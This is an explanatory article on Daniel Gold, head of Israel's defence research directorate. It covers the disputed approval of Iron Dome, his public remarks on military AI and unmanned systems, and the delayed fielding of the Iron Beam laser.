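# Daniel Gold, head of Israel's defence research directorate, and his public statements on military AI

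## Who is Daniel Gold, and how did he get Iron Dome built?

Daniel Gold, usually called Danny, is an Israeli electronics engineer and a brigadier general in the reserves. In 2016 he became head of MAFAT, the directorate that plans and funds Israel's defence research. He is best known for starting the project that became Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down short-range rockets with guided missiles. He began it in 2005 as head of a unit inside MAFAT and, according to Israel's official auditor, did not wait for required approvals. Gold has disputed that finding ever since.

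### MAFAT and its R&D Unit

MAFAT is the Hebrew acronym for what English documents call the Directorate of Defense Research and Development. It belongs jointly to the Defense Ministry and the military, and its head reports to both the ministry's director general and the chief of the general staff. Roughly 1,000 people work there, three-quarters of them in uniform. MAFAT chooses which technologies to pursue, places contracts with companies such as Rafael, Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit Systems, and supervises the work until the armed forces can use the result. Separate administrations within it manage missile defence, drones and satellites.

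The R&D Unit, another part of MAFAT, starts and manages military research projects in fields that run from missiles and radar to electronic warfare. Its head works under the head of MAFAT. Gold held this post when Iron Dome began. Shmuel Keren headed MAFAT while approval for the project was still being contested, and accounts that put Gold in charge of the whole directorate in 2005 confuse the two jobs. The difference matters because much of the later quarrel concerns what a unit head may decide on his own.

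Gold grew up in Tel Aviv, the son of Holocaust survivors from Hungary. He studied electronic engineering at the Technion, joined the air force in 1983 and worked there on electronics, munitions and electronic warfare. He holds two doctorates from Tel Aviv University, one in electronic engineering and one in business administration. Biographies usually give 2014 as the year he left the military, although he was already a reserve officer when Israel Hayom interviewed him in late 2012 for *The gray matter behind the Iron Dome*. He founded a company, Gold Technology and Entrepreneurship, and returned in 2016 to run the directorate he had once served in. The US National Academy of Engineering has since elected him a member (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Head of DDR&D Elected to U.S. National Academy of Engineering*, 2025).

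### From a committee to a contract

Gold has given two dates for the idea of Iron Dome. In 2023 he told The Week, an Indian news magazine, that he had recognised the rocket problem in the late 1990s, as head of the R&D Unit, and had assigned his team to explore defences. In the 2012 interview he dated the idea to 2004. The later date fits the record better, since he took over the unit in 2004, the same year the military first asked for such a system.

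The best record of those years is the State Comptroller of Israel's *תהליך קבלת ההחלטות לפיתוח ולהצטיידות במערכות להגנה אקטיבית כנגד רקטות קרקע-קרקע* (2009), an audit of how Israel decided to develop and buy defences against rockets. The audit is hostile to Gold, but Micha Lindenstrauss, the comptroller at the time, had access to minutes and letters and dated nearly everything. Israeli officials had considered shooting down Katyushas, the rockets Hezbollah fired from Lebanon, several times and had judged it impractical each time. Then in June 2004 four Qassams, crude rockets from Gaza, hit the town of Sderot. MAFAT asked the defence industries for ideas that August. In October the deputy chief of staff, Dan Halutz, told MAFAT to find a way to intercept Qassams, and Gold set up a team from across the services.

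Gold told Israel Hayom that the team came up with 24 ideas and rejected them all. The rejected ideas included lasers and rapid-fire guns, which critics would keep recommending for years. He wanted a missile cheap enough to use against a cheap rocket, so the team worked on a low-cost warhead and a low-cost seeker, the sensor that steers a missile to its target. The goal was an interceptor that cost some tens of thousands of dollars. The team eventually chose Rafael to build the missile and lead the project, a subsidiary of Israel Aerospace Industries to supply the radar, and mPrest, a little-known software firm, to write the control system.

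On 3 August 2005 Gold decided to go ahead with Iron Dome. His programme covered research and a demonstration, which he wanted within 18 months, then full development within three years, and then procurement. Despite this tight schedule, his organisation did not ask Rafael for a price on the first stage until the end of March 2006.

In *High Risk and High Reward*, a newspaper article published after Iron Dome had proved itself, Gold wrote that most military and technological leaders showed no faith in the project and withheld money when it mattered. The comptroller's documents support much of this account. In February 2006 the military's own centre for systems analysis recommended halting the demonstration programme, or at least submitting it to a proper review, but MAFAT continued with it.

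The war with Hezbollah that summer changed the politics around Iron Dome. About 4,000 rockets landed in northern Israel and killed 44 civilians. In August the defence minister, Amir Peretz, called Iron Dome the most important current project, while Moshe Kaplinsky, by then the deputy chief of staff, warned against making decisions right after a month in the shelters. In November MAFAT told Rafael to begin full development, although there was no purchase order. Peretz and the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, chose Iron Dome in February 2007, and the ministry signed a contract with Rafael in April. In June the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, still refused to approve the project because it had no budget. A committee of ministers gave the government's approval on 23 December 2007, more than two years after Gold's decision and eight months after the contract.

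Gold says he paid for the start from a general development budget covering many projects, and that Rafael matched the sum because he promised more money within a year or two. As a fallback, he found civilian investors who agreed to keep tens of millions of dollars ready without knowing what the product was, but he never needed them. Rafael's matching contribution is harder to confirm. The State Comptroller of Israel, using Rafael's papers, put total investment by December 2007 at tens of millions of shekels, with MAFAT's orders covering about 75%, which would leave Rafael with a quarter. But that total includes the first order under the 2007 contract, so the two may still have split the cost evenly in the early months.

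Iron Dome entered service in March 2011 and shot down its first rocket from Gaza on 7 April. In September 2012 Gold and the development team received the Israel Defense Prize. He has often said that the system was built in a fifth of the usual time, about three years instead of 15, and at a tenth of the usual cost. He slightly exaggerates the speed. Ministers heard in February 2007 that a first battery would be ready about two and a half years after the contract, in autumn 2009. It took nearly four years from the contract, and more than five and a half from Gold's own decision, which is still very fast for a new missile system. His cost claim cannot be checked as stated, because he does not say which systems he is comparing.

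### How it works, and how well

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each holding 20 Tamir interceptor missiles. The radar detects a rocket soon after launch and tracks it. Because the rocket is unguided, the control centre can use the first part of its flight to calculate roughly where it will land. If it is heading for open country, the crew lets it fall. If it is heading for a defended area, the battery launches a Tamir, which steers towards the rocket using its own sensor and explodes close by, destroying it with the blast and fragments.

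The system is affordable because it does not fire at every rocket. A Tamir interceptor cost more than $50,000 in 2012, according to Israel Hayom, while a Qassam rocket costs very little. For the same reason, the interception rate counts only the rockets the battery tried to stop, which are far fewer than the rockets fired.

Iron Dome's first big test was eight days of fighting in November 2012. By the Israeli military's count, militants in Gaza fired some 1,500 rockets and Iron Dome intercepted 421, a stated success rate of 90%. Those figures imply that the batteries engaged about 468 rockets (421 divided by 0.9) and missed about 47. They didn't try to hit the other thousand or so. The 90% rate, which is the one that makes headlines, covers only the rockets Iron Dome engaged. It intercepted 28% of all the rockets fired (421 out of 1,500).

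Iron Dome's official interception rate has varied. An analysis that the Jerusalem Post obtained in December 2011 put it at 75% and attributed some of the misses to a radar fault. In 2023 Gold told The Week that it had reached 96%. All these figures come from people who run the system or built it.

Outsiders have disputed the claimed interception rates, most sharply over what counts as an interception. Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied amateur videos of the 2012 fighting and argued that the true rate was probably 10% or less. He reasoned that an interceptor that meets a rocket nearly head-on can drive fragments into the explosive at its front, but one that arrives from the side or from behind will mostly puncture an empty tube, and the live warhead will still fall. Postol read the smoke trails in the videos as showing interceptors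 in the wrong position most of the time.

Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile-defence administration, was among those who answered him. A trail ends when the interceptor's motor burns out, so a video cannot show the last moments of the approach. And if nine in ten warheads had survived, towns in southern Israel would have recorded far more damage than they did. (Rubin was no uncritical friend of the project. In July 2007 he was one of a group that urged the defence minister to develop a laser alongside it.)

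In 2018 Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, compared casualties and damage per rocket across several conflicts instead of relying on the videos. He estimated that Iron Dome stopped under a third of threatening rockets in November 2012 and 59 to 75% in the 2014 Gaza war. This method also has a weakness, because shelters, warnings and the rockets themselves changed between wars, but it does measure what the public cares about. His estimates suggest that Iron Dome worked and improved, but fell some way short of the official figure.

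The State Comptroller is the obvious body to assess interception rates, because its office can see classified material. It examined the country's air defences in *Audit of Aerial Defense in the Defense Establishment* (2025). After consulting the bodies responsible for military secrecy, the comptroller decided to withhold the report from the Knesset and the public, so outsiders cannot use any findings on interception rates.

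### The charge against Gold

In his 2009 audit, Lindenstrauss examined who had decided to build Iron Dome and whether they had the authority to do so. He did not assess the engineering or whether the system would work.

Gold relied on Defense Ministry directive 20.02, which lets MAFAT approve what it calls pre-development, meaning work to study whether an idea is feasible and reduce the technical risks. Under a General Staff order, full development of any project above 220 million shekels needed the consent of the chief of staff and the defence minister. Since 2003, ministers had also had to approve in advance any multi-year weapons programme above 700 million. Iron Dome was far above both thresholds. In November 2007, MAFAT itself estimated that developing and buying it would cost several billion shekels.

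Lindenstrauss found that Gold broke the directive in August 2005 when he decided to develop Iron Dome, set its timetable and ordered a "telescopic" schedule, in which each stage starts before the previous one has ended. The later stages were outside MAFAT's authority, so ordering the overlap was a decision for the chief of staff, the minister and the government.

Gold told Israel Hayom that he had stayed within his powers as head of research and development. He said he had combined basic research with the start of full development, which he did not consider a shortcut, and had chosen not to wait years for the paperwork. "It is a gray area," he said. MAFAT had made a similar case to the auditors in 2008, saying that the August 2005 decision had set a direction, not ordered a weapon, and that overlapping stages were normal in modern project management.

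Lindenstrauss himself criticised the ministry for never defining terms such as "telescopic development" or "demonstration programme", and he accepted that this vagueness allowed MAFAT to begin full development under the name of pre-development. But the documents in the audit suggest that Gold found the vagueness more useful than confusing. In June 2006 he told the minister that the demonstration was part of pre-development. In September he said at a meeting that he had no interest in drifting along with a feasibility check and wanted to get a project going. In October he decided that the demonstration could count as either pre-development or full development. By January 2007 MAFAT was presenting it to military planners as a stage of full development.

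The same audit also criticised Ashkenazi, who as the ministry's director general had authorised full development of a second interceptor, then called Magic Wand, without the power to do so. According to *Anti missile system not thought out*, a Jerusalem Post news report from the day the audit was published, most of the criticism fell on the military's planners, who by July 2008 had still not written down what they needed Iron Dome to do. Some coverage went further than the audit and overstated the spending. Glickman reported in *Comptroller finds 'severe flaws' in development of anti-missile systems* that the state had spent billions before the army defined its needs, but the billions were the estimated price of the finished systems. By the end of 2007, spending on Iron Dome was in the tens of millions of shekels.

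The ministry called the report "a badge of honor". Officers told Israel National News that an army must sometimes act first and seek approval afterwards. Two years later, Iron Dome began intercepting rockets, and most people in Israel considered the matter closed.

Iron Dome's success settles part of the dispute. Lindenstrauss had warned that the disorder could produce a system that failed to meet the military's needs and wasted money, and Haaretz ran a commentary calling Iron Dome a foreseeable failure. Even on Armstrong's estimates, those predictions were largely wrong. Before 2009, the comptroller had also faulted the military for its slowness over the Qassams and noted that it never asked for a short-range interceptor, according to Ynetnews' *Comptroller's report reveals failure in dealing with Qassam threat*. That helps Gold's case, because waiting for the military to ask might have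 meant a long delay.

The charge about authority does not depend on whether Iron Dome worked. Rules of this kind are meant for decisions made before anyone knows how a project will turn out, as was the case in 2005. Keren, Gold's superior, warned the minister in November 2006 that if production started before development was finished and the design then had to change, the money already spent would be wasted. MAFAT's cost estimate then rose by about 40% in eight months. When Olmert backed the project in February 2007, no one told him that the military had not finished its analysis. The military later conceded to the auditors that the project had been approved too early.

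In Gold's defence, the early gamble was small, and elected ministers could have stopped the project at any point before the large sums arrived. But when they chose not to, a contractor was already at work and a war had just ended. The approvals were supposed to keep that kind of pressure out of the decision.

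## What has Gold said about artificial intelligence and robots in war?

Gold has said since 2017 that machines can take over dangerous jobs from soldiers, and since 2023 that AI can process more data than people can. He has said very little about how much a machine should do without a person's approval. He is more careful about dates than Eyal Zamir and Amir Baram, the two directors general he has recently served under at the Defense Ministry.

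### From driverless cars to unmanned tanks

In 2017, about a year after taking over MAFAT, Gold briefed military reporters on what the army could expect. According to The Jerusalem Post, his list included face recognition, an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors), two unmanned submarines and a new armoured vehicle called Carmel. He said advanced cameras and other technology had helped prevent attacks during the recent violence in the West Bank, but the newspaper gave no figures and did not report whether those cameras used face recognition.

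"If we can have a driverless car, then we can develop an unmanned tank," Gold told Israel National News, adding that such a tank would do its job with virtually no danger to human life. But according to the same article, military vehicles have to cross ground that looks nothing like a normal road, a problem the car industry had not solved. Progress with driverless cars also does not settle how an unmanned tank would choose what to shoot at.

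Two of the weapons MAFAT presented that year divided the work between person and machine differently. DUKE, a quadcopter, carried a firearm so that soldiers could hit snipers without entering their line of fire. Its developers had to keep it steady in the air and make remote fire accurate, which implies that a person pulled the trigger from a distance. SMASH, a sight for assault rifles, controls the timing of the shot. The soldier picks a target and holds down the trigger to shoot, but the rifle fires only when the target is in the centre of the sights. Israel National News stressed that the sight blocks or allows fire but never starts it. The outlet also reported that trials had produced more hits and less harm to bystanders, without giving numbers.

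### What became of Carmel

Gold told reporters in 2017 that Carmel would "constitute a quantum leap" in armoured vehicles. He described a fairly cheap, 35-ton tracked vehicle built for the kind of narrow streets where Israeli soldiers had fought in Gaza in 2014. MAFAT was developing it with the ministry's tank directorate and expected the work to take a decade or more.

The Carmel tank was planned for a crew of two working with the hatches closed, compared with four in the Merkava, Israel's main tank. Closed hatches protect the crew but leave them nearly blind, and halving the crew doubles each person's work. AI had to make up for the lost visibility and the extra work. The Defense Post's *IAI to Lead Development of Israel's Future Carmel Tank* described a vehicle with enough automatic and autonomous systems to act as a "third soldier".

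Three companies showed their designs in 2019 after a month of trials, which Israel Defense described in *IMOD, IDF Reveal Carmel AFV Demonstrators*. Each company had a week of combat scenarios, and MAFAT's experts scored the results. Elbit gave the crew a helmet display, adapted from one for the F-35 fighter, that let them "see" through the hull. Rafael surrounded the crew with a view of the outside, marked with targets and friendly troops. Its software could plan the mission, drive and run all the weapons at once. Israel Aerospace Industries used a panoramic screen, a control stick like a game console's, and a central program that spotted threats and directed the crew's attention to the most serious ones.

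All three combined many sensors into one picture and used software to pick out what mattered. In a 2021 interview with Gold, The Jerusalem Post reported that the crew could order the vehicle to search for several targets at once, rank them, and drive itself off-road. The vehicle performs these tasks autonomously once a person orders them. The published accounts are less clear about who decides to fire. Israel Defense wrote that the soldiers would make only the decisions that the mechanism "cannot (yet) make by itself". By that description, a better machine would take over those decisions too.

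By 2019 the project's purpose had also changed, and Israel Defense now reported that the programme "does not produce a new vehicle". In 2021 the ministry chose Israel Aerospace Industries to lead the next phase. The company's *IAI Selected as Prime Contractor for the Carmel Program* described this phase as a combat team built around a two-person vehicle. Shephard Media's *Israel bets on AI with Carmel* reported that the company was to show the technology on an older tracked vehicle by mid-2022. Israel Hayom (2021) reported that parts of Carmel would go into the Eitan, a wheeled troop carrier that Israel was already developing.

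A member of the ministry's Carmel team set out the second phase at a conference in November 2022. According to Janes, two crewed vehicles would operate with "a whole host of unmanned platforms". A smaller force would put fewer people at risk, so commanders would be less likely to abandon a mission because of casualties. The Eitan for these trials would have four operator stations, compared with a crew of two in the 2019 demonstrations. The extra operators may be needed to run the unmanned vehicles, in which case supervising them would use up some of the labour that AI saved in driving and watching.

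The Algemeiner's *Israel Defense Industries Unveil Prototypes for New Generation Armored Vehicles* reported an early official forecast that Carmel would be active by 2025 or 2027. No Carmel vehicle has appeared in the ministry's main production plans. In *Israel Defense Procurement Committee Approves Approximately $1.5B Plan*, the ministry's announcement of a $1.5 billion expansion of armoured vehicle production, Baram praised the Merkava, the Eitan and the Namer, a heavy troop carrier.

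The Defense Ministry is still pursuing the idea behind the second phase. In December 2026 Brig. Gen. Shai Amiel, who runs the tank directorate, said that an upgraded Eitan would "very soon" fight alongside robots, and that work had begun on a completely new tank design. "The human inside the vehicle will prevail, and the robots will assist him," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals initiative to completely redesign tank*. This is close to what the Carmel team described four years earlier, and it is still a plan. Gold's quantum leap has so far produced components and a combat concept, but no new class of vehicle.

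### Software for operators who are not experts

At an AI conference at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, Gold said that MAFAT was combining AI with new kinds of sensors and complex physics to get through immense amounts of raw data, The Jerusalem Post reported. Raw data is what a sensor records before any processing. A radar, for example, picks up a stream of faint echoes, and ordinary software discards most of them before an operator sees a dot on a screen. A program trained on the full stream may find useful patterns in the discarded echoes, such as those that distinguish a small drone from a bird. Gold gave no example of his own, so it is hard to judge how far MAFAT had got.

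Gold also described a fast new app, saying "the operator doesn't need to be an expert in the field" to use it. He said MAFAT was cutting the time it needed to set up a new AI platform from a year to a month, as part of a wider effort to work faster with startups.

The appeal to an army of conscripts and reservists is clear, because skilled analysts take years to train. But an expert also notices when the software is wrong. Someone without that knowledge is less able to check its answers and will probably accept them more often. The newspaper's account does not include what the app was for or how its users would catch mistakes. Catching them matters far more for a tool that labels people or vehicles as hostile than for one that sorts maintenance records.

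### The AI and Autonomy Administration

Gold's directorate, MAFAT, gained an AI and Autonomy Administration on 31 December 2024. The idea came from Zamir, then the defence ministry's director general, who said he had seen the need for it when he took up his post two years earlier. It was the ministry's first new administration in more than two decades, and joined MAFAT's older ones for missile defence and satellites. According to Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), it leads research, development and "force build-up" in AI and autonomous systems for every branch of the military. Force build-up means acquiring equipment and preparing units to use it.

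At the ceremony Gold said the mission was "to achieve global leadership in military AI and autonomy", but he did not say how leadership would be measured. He said the administration would bring researchers and operators together and work with MAFAT's other administrations, which suggests that the others keep their own AI projects.

Outside specialists welcomed the office. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said that Israel's ministry already integrated AI better than any other country's. Lappin, who quoted him in *Israel's new AI initiative is set to enhance its military edge*, gave no figures to support the comparison. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made the more useful point that an army has to change how it fights to get much out of AI, and can't just add it to a tank. Israeli officials also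 had a practical motive. Greenberg (2025) reported in *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* that they were counting on autonomous weapons to help in wars that demand a lot of manpower.

Zamir went further than Gold in his public statements about these weapons. On 10 December 2024, three weeks before the ceremony, he told a conference at Tel Aviv University that future battlefields could include "fully autonomous units operating as one, capable of making their own decisions". He expected AI robots to dominate land, air and sea within 10 to 15 years, maybe sooner. Gold spoke at the same event, but All Israel News' *Top Israeli defense official says AI a 'game changer' for future warfare* (2024) quoted him only on air defence and startups. At the inauguration, Zamir was milder and spoke of soldiers and autonomous systems "working in concert". The two approaches require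 different amounts of human judgement, and Gold has not said publicly which one MAFAT is working towards.

In December 2025 Yaron Sarig, who heads the new administration, told MAFAT's conference, "This is the first robotics war." He said that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems, from drone swarms to ground robots. Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) does not break that figure down by type or define "autonomous". The claim to be first is hard to defend, because Russia and Ukraine had been fighting each other with far more drones. Sarig also called robotics "a critical bridge to the world of AI", and said that AI would in future be part of every weapon and of what every soldier can do. If most weapons did not yet use AI, many of the machines he counted were probably fairly simple and controlled by a person.

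MAFAT develops such machines but does not command them in battle, and in 2026 the army began to build its own organisation for that. In September, *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026) reported that the army would set up a branch for AI and autonomous warfare to oversee robots on land, at sea and in the air. In October, *Israel unveils new IDF 'Space Force' to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reported a new robotics brigade. Zamir, by then chief of staff, said in November that the military must become a world leader in AI and robotics, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*. Gold had the same aim for MAFAT two years earlier. In early December, Sky News Arabia reported that the army was still working to create the branch.

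### Satellite pictures and factories

Gold gave Ynetnews a long interview, *We have a production line of surprises for the next war*, a week after the military received its first Iron Beam laser in December 2025. Asked how he attracts talent from around the world, he described MAFAT's public data competitions. In one, he said, MAFAT sent out thousands of satellite pictures and challenged people to find a red car with someone in it. MAFAT awards prizes after a round of training and testing.

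In contests of this kind, the organiser usually publishes a set of images with the right answers attached, which contestants use to train their programs. The organiser then scores the programs on other images, whose answers it has kept back, so that nobody can win by memorising. Gold said that contestants get prestige and MAFAT gets "instant access to global knowledge" for a small investment.

His example is odd if he meant it literally. In the sharpest commercial satellite pictures, a pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a car is roughly 15 pixels long and 6 wide, and its roof hides anyone inside. He may have been simplifying a harder task, or thinking of photographs from aircraft. Either way, a program that wins on the organiser's pictures could still fail in dust and smoke against people who are trying to hide.

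Israel had used up large numbers of interceptors against Iran and was speeding up production of all its missile defences. In the same interview, Gold said, "My direction is to integrate robotics and AI into production lines," to raise output and cut costs. He gave no targets. This may still be one of the more consequential uses he has described, because an air defence fails when it runs out of missiles, however good its software is. People with access to the factories' output and costs could also verify this claim more easily than most of his others.

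### Baram's ten years

Baram, Zamir's successor as director general, told the Defense Tech Conference in Tel Aviv on 2 December 2026 that "all wars may be led by robots in 10 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*. That would be 2036, within the 2034 to 2039 range implied by Zamir's earlier forecast.

The newspaper asked Gold about it the same day, and he would not commit to a deadline. He listed what the army already had in the field, which The Jerusalem Post's *DDR&D's Gold says Arrow 4 defense system to be deployed 'much faster'* paraphrased as autonomous drones, unmanned vessels on and under the sea, robots that check tunnels for booby traps, unmanned D9 bulldozers and other unmanned ground vehicles. He did not dispute the direction of Baram's forecast, and had himself promised unmanned tanks in 2017.

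"Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. A person steers a remote-controlled machine from elsewhere, usually by watching its camera feed. An automated machine follows a fixed routine, such as flying between set points. An autonomous machine works out how to complete a task when conditions differ from the plan, such as by finding its way through an unmapped tunnel. Many machines combine all three. For example, a drone can hold itself steady and fly home unaided while its operator makes every decision about what to attack.

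Only the aerial drones on Gold's list are labelled "autonomous", and the article does not explain which tasks they perform alone. A driver with a screen and a joystick could operate the bulldozers, and perhaps the tunnel robots too. Machines underground or underwater have more need for independence because radio signals barely pass through earth or seawater, so they must either trail a cable or operate by themselves for a while. The list is good evidence that Israel has moved people out of dangerous vehicles, but weak evidence for Baram's forecast, since a war "led by robots" would need machines that make decisions as well as drive.

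### Who decides to fire?

Gold does not explain in any of these interviews and speeches when a person must approve an attack, what happens when the software is wrong, or how MAFAT applies the law of war to its machines. His closest remark, in 2017, was about removing danger to human life, but it concerned the people who would otherwise be inside the vehicle. He may have addressed these subjects elsewhere, in Hebrew or in closed meetings. His interviewers have not pressed him on them either. Ynetnews asked about Iran, budgets, boycotts and exports, and printed no question about human control.

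The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Software that finds and ranks targets shapes those judgements even when a human gives the final order. Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), an interview with Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, opens with the warning that the gap between what is technically possible and what international law can regulate is widening daily. The warning is about armies in general, not MAFAT in particular.

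The harshest criticism of Israel's military AI concerns software that journalists attribute to military intelligence. In April 2024, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

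The military and the officers disagree about what the software did and what the human check involved. Analysts could follow a rule to examine every target and still have only 20 seconds for each, so the military's denial does not fully answer the officers' account.

Gold has not presented Lavender as a MAFAT project, and criticism of Lavender is not evidence about Carmel or the unmanned bulldozers. But he has claimed credit for MAFAT technology that helps Israel find particular people. When Ynetnews asked him for an example of technology that had created its own demand, he cited the war with Iran and capabilities that MAFAT had begun developing 25 years earlier. "How do you know where senior figures are, which building, which floor?" he said, and added that this was not the work of human informants. He did not mention AI, and nothing he said connects this work to Lavender.

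Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute has a broader objection, which would also apply to MAFAT's projects. She said in Breaking Defense's *Israel's Axon Vision CEO talks AI in ground combat in Gaza* that replacing people with technology comes "at the cost of dulling human intuition" and cuts soldiers off from the battlefield. Gold's app for non-expert operators is a fair example of this trade-off. Roy Riftin, whose company Axon Vision sells AI for ground combat, said in the same article that the software must guard against false identifications and that a human must stay in the loop.

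Israeli officials answer such worries mainly by saying that the technology saves their own soldiers' lives. When Zamir opened the AI and Autonomy Administration, he promised fewer casualties and a faster "operational tempo". Sending a robot into a tunnel ahead of a soldier clearly helps reduce casualties. But a faster tempo can leave people less time to check each target carefully before they approve it.

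## Have Gold's forecasts about lasers, missile defence and space come true?

Gold avoids dates when he talks about robots, but he has given several for lasers and missiles. The oldest has held up well. In 2012 he thought Israel would be ready to begin full development of a powerful laser in seven or eight years, and the ministry placed its first order in 2021. He was too optimistic about when the finished weapon would be ready for combat. Most of his newer dates, for airborne lasers and the Arrow 4 interceptor, have yet to arrive.

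### Iron Dome's "little brother"

In 2012 critics asked why Israel had chosen missiles when a laser shot would cost about $2,000 and a Tamir interceptor more than $50,000. Gold told Israel Hayom that MAFAT was developing a very powerful laser, "but the world, and we, are not there yet". He said even a finished laser would always be Iron Dome's "little brother" and be controlled by Iron Dome. Clouds would block it and rapid salvos would overwhelm it. It would also protect only a small area, so Israel would need far more lasers than the 13 to 15 Iron Dome batteries that could cover the country.

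These limits follow from how the weapon works. According to Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*, it focuses a 100-kilowatt beam on its target for several seconds, until the heated structure fails. Shahaf writes in *Iron Beam laser system is about to rewrite air defense* that Iron Dome's radar finds the target and the control system chooses between a missile and the laser. A rotating mount then points the beam, while "adaptive optics" continuously correct for the way moving air bends it. In the first combat shot, in 2024, the beam broke the wing of a drone about two kilometres away, and the drone spun into the ground.

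Cloud and haze scatter laser light before enough of it reaches the target. In Calcalist's *Iron Beam laser interception system*, Rafael's chief executive, Yoav Turgeman, spoke of recent breakthroughs on this problem. But in March 2026, Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, still listed fog, dust storms and clouds among the weapon's weaknesses.

The number of drones a laser can stop in a salvo depends on how long it needs for each one. If each target takes five seconds, including the time to swing the beam to the next one, one beam can stop 12 a minute. Stopping 60 drones that arrive within a minute would therefore take five beams, all in range and with a clear view. A stronger beam would need less time per target, but it would also produce more heat. Yehoshua Kalisky of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies told Globes that the laser turns only 30% of its energy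 into light. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt beam draws about 333 kilowatts, and the cooling system has to remove the other 233 as heat.

A laser with a range of 10 kilometres covers a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Israel's area is roughly 22,000 square kilometres, so covering the country would take about 70 lasers even if the circles fitted together without overlapping. Calcalist's *Israel's Iron Beam laser may take three to four years* put the eventual need at several hundred.

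### What a shot costs

Shahaf puts the price of an Iron Beam shot at about half a dollar. At that price, the missile costs 100,000 times as much as the laser shot, up from 25 times as much in 2012. Half a dollar is plausible as the cost of electricity, since five seconds at 333 kilowatts uses less than half a kilowatt-hour. The lasers that critics favoured in 2012 got their energy from chemicals, which helps explain why the figure for a laser shot was higher then.

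But neither price includes the machine. Each laser costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Ynetnews' *The real cost of Israel's 'Iron Beam' laser*, although Globes gave the figure as tens of millions of shekels, about a third as much. At an assumed $30 million, one laser costs as much as 600 Tamirs, so it would have to shoot down 600 targets to pay for itself, leaving out upkeep and the price of the Iron Dome battery. Kochav told Calcalist that anyone who divides the whole investment by the number of successful interceptions will struggle to reach the promised $5 each. He is right for now because there have been so few interceptions, but the average would fall with heavy use, and a laser can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling.

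### From forecast to handover

Gold's 2012 forecast was for 2019 or 2020. Rafael, the company developing the laser, was much less accurate. Shahaf reports that in 2014 it expected an operational system within two years, and that according to announcements in 2018, one would be ready within a year. In 2020 Rafael built a laser that shot down drones in tests, and a year later the ministry ordered a few systems for 400 million shekels. So Gold's estimate was off by about a year at most. But he was not an outside observer, since from 2016 he ran the directorate that funded such work, and Shahaf blames the earlier delays on thin budgets.

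Israel used lasers in combat during the war that began in October 2023, before Iron Beam was ready. In autumn 2024 it sent prototypes of two smaller related systems, Iron Beam M and Lite Beam, to the north, with engineers alongside the soldiers. The ministry later credited them with intercepting nearly 40 Hezbollah drones. Gold told Ynetnews in early January 2026 that "we improvised with a lab prototype" and put the number above 40. The ministry has not said how many drones the lasers missed, so the total does not give an interception rate. In Israel Hayom's *How Israel's secret laser weapon went from lab to battlefield*, the officer in charge of lasers in the air force stressed that this was not the full system and would not make Iron Dome obsolete.

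Iron Beam went through five weeks of decisive trials in summer 2025. On 1 December Gold announced that development was complete and that the military would receive "initial operational capability" on 30 December, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Beam Laser System Development Complete* (2025). The ministry handed over the first system two days early. Israel Katz, the defence minister, said the system had achieved "full operational maturity", Janes reported.

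### Why the laser was not ready

Gold missed his date if initial operational capability has its normal meaning, that a first unit can use the weapon in combat. About two months after the handover, Israel was at war with Iran again, and Hezbollah joined in. Dozens of drones crossed from Lebanon, and some flew undisturbed until helicopters or soldiers with rifles shot them down. Calcalist reported early in the fighting that Iron Beam had not intercepted anything.

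The military admitted on 12 March that it was not using the laser regularly. Six days later it confirmed for the first time that the laser had taken part in operations, according to a headline on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. Crews may have used it occasionally before the air force formally accepted it. By August the military still had only one system, which was not operational, according to Ynetnews' *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (2026).

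Officials have given several explanations. Senior Rafael figures said the system still needed adjustments. Earlier in the year, the company's chairman, Yuval Steinitz, had estimated that the process would take only days. The air force said on 1 May that it needed 14 batteries for a significant effect, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel advancing Arrow 4, Iron Beam laser, microwave anti-drone systems*. Ynetnews suggested that budget pressure might be a factor and reported that the ministry had not ordered more units. But Yehuda Elmakayes, a senior MAFAT officer, had said that parliament had already approved money for all the batteries needed at this stage, according to The Jerusalem Post.

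Unfinished technical work and integration with the other air defences probably explain why the one delivered system was still not ready eight months later, though the ministry has not disclosed the main cause. A shortage of money or batteries explains only why lasers could not protect the whole north. Gold told Globes in September 2026 that the delay "does not depend only on us." That is fair, since Rafael has to make the adjustments and the air force has to accept the result, but he knew this when he announced the date.

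The outlook has since improved a little. In August a senior industry official told Calcalist that the laser was three or four years from full operational maturity, but that Rafael would deliver many more systems by the end of 2026. In November The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reported strong progress in building the systems and plans to use them more widely by the year's end. Some of its sources still thought the laser would take years to overtake Iron Dome as the main short-range defence.

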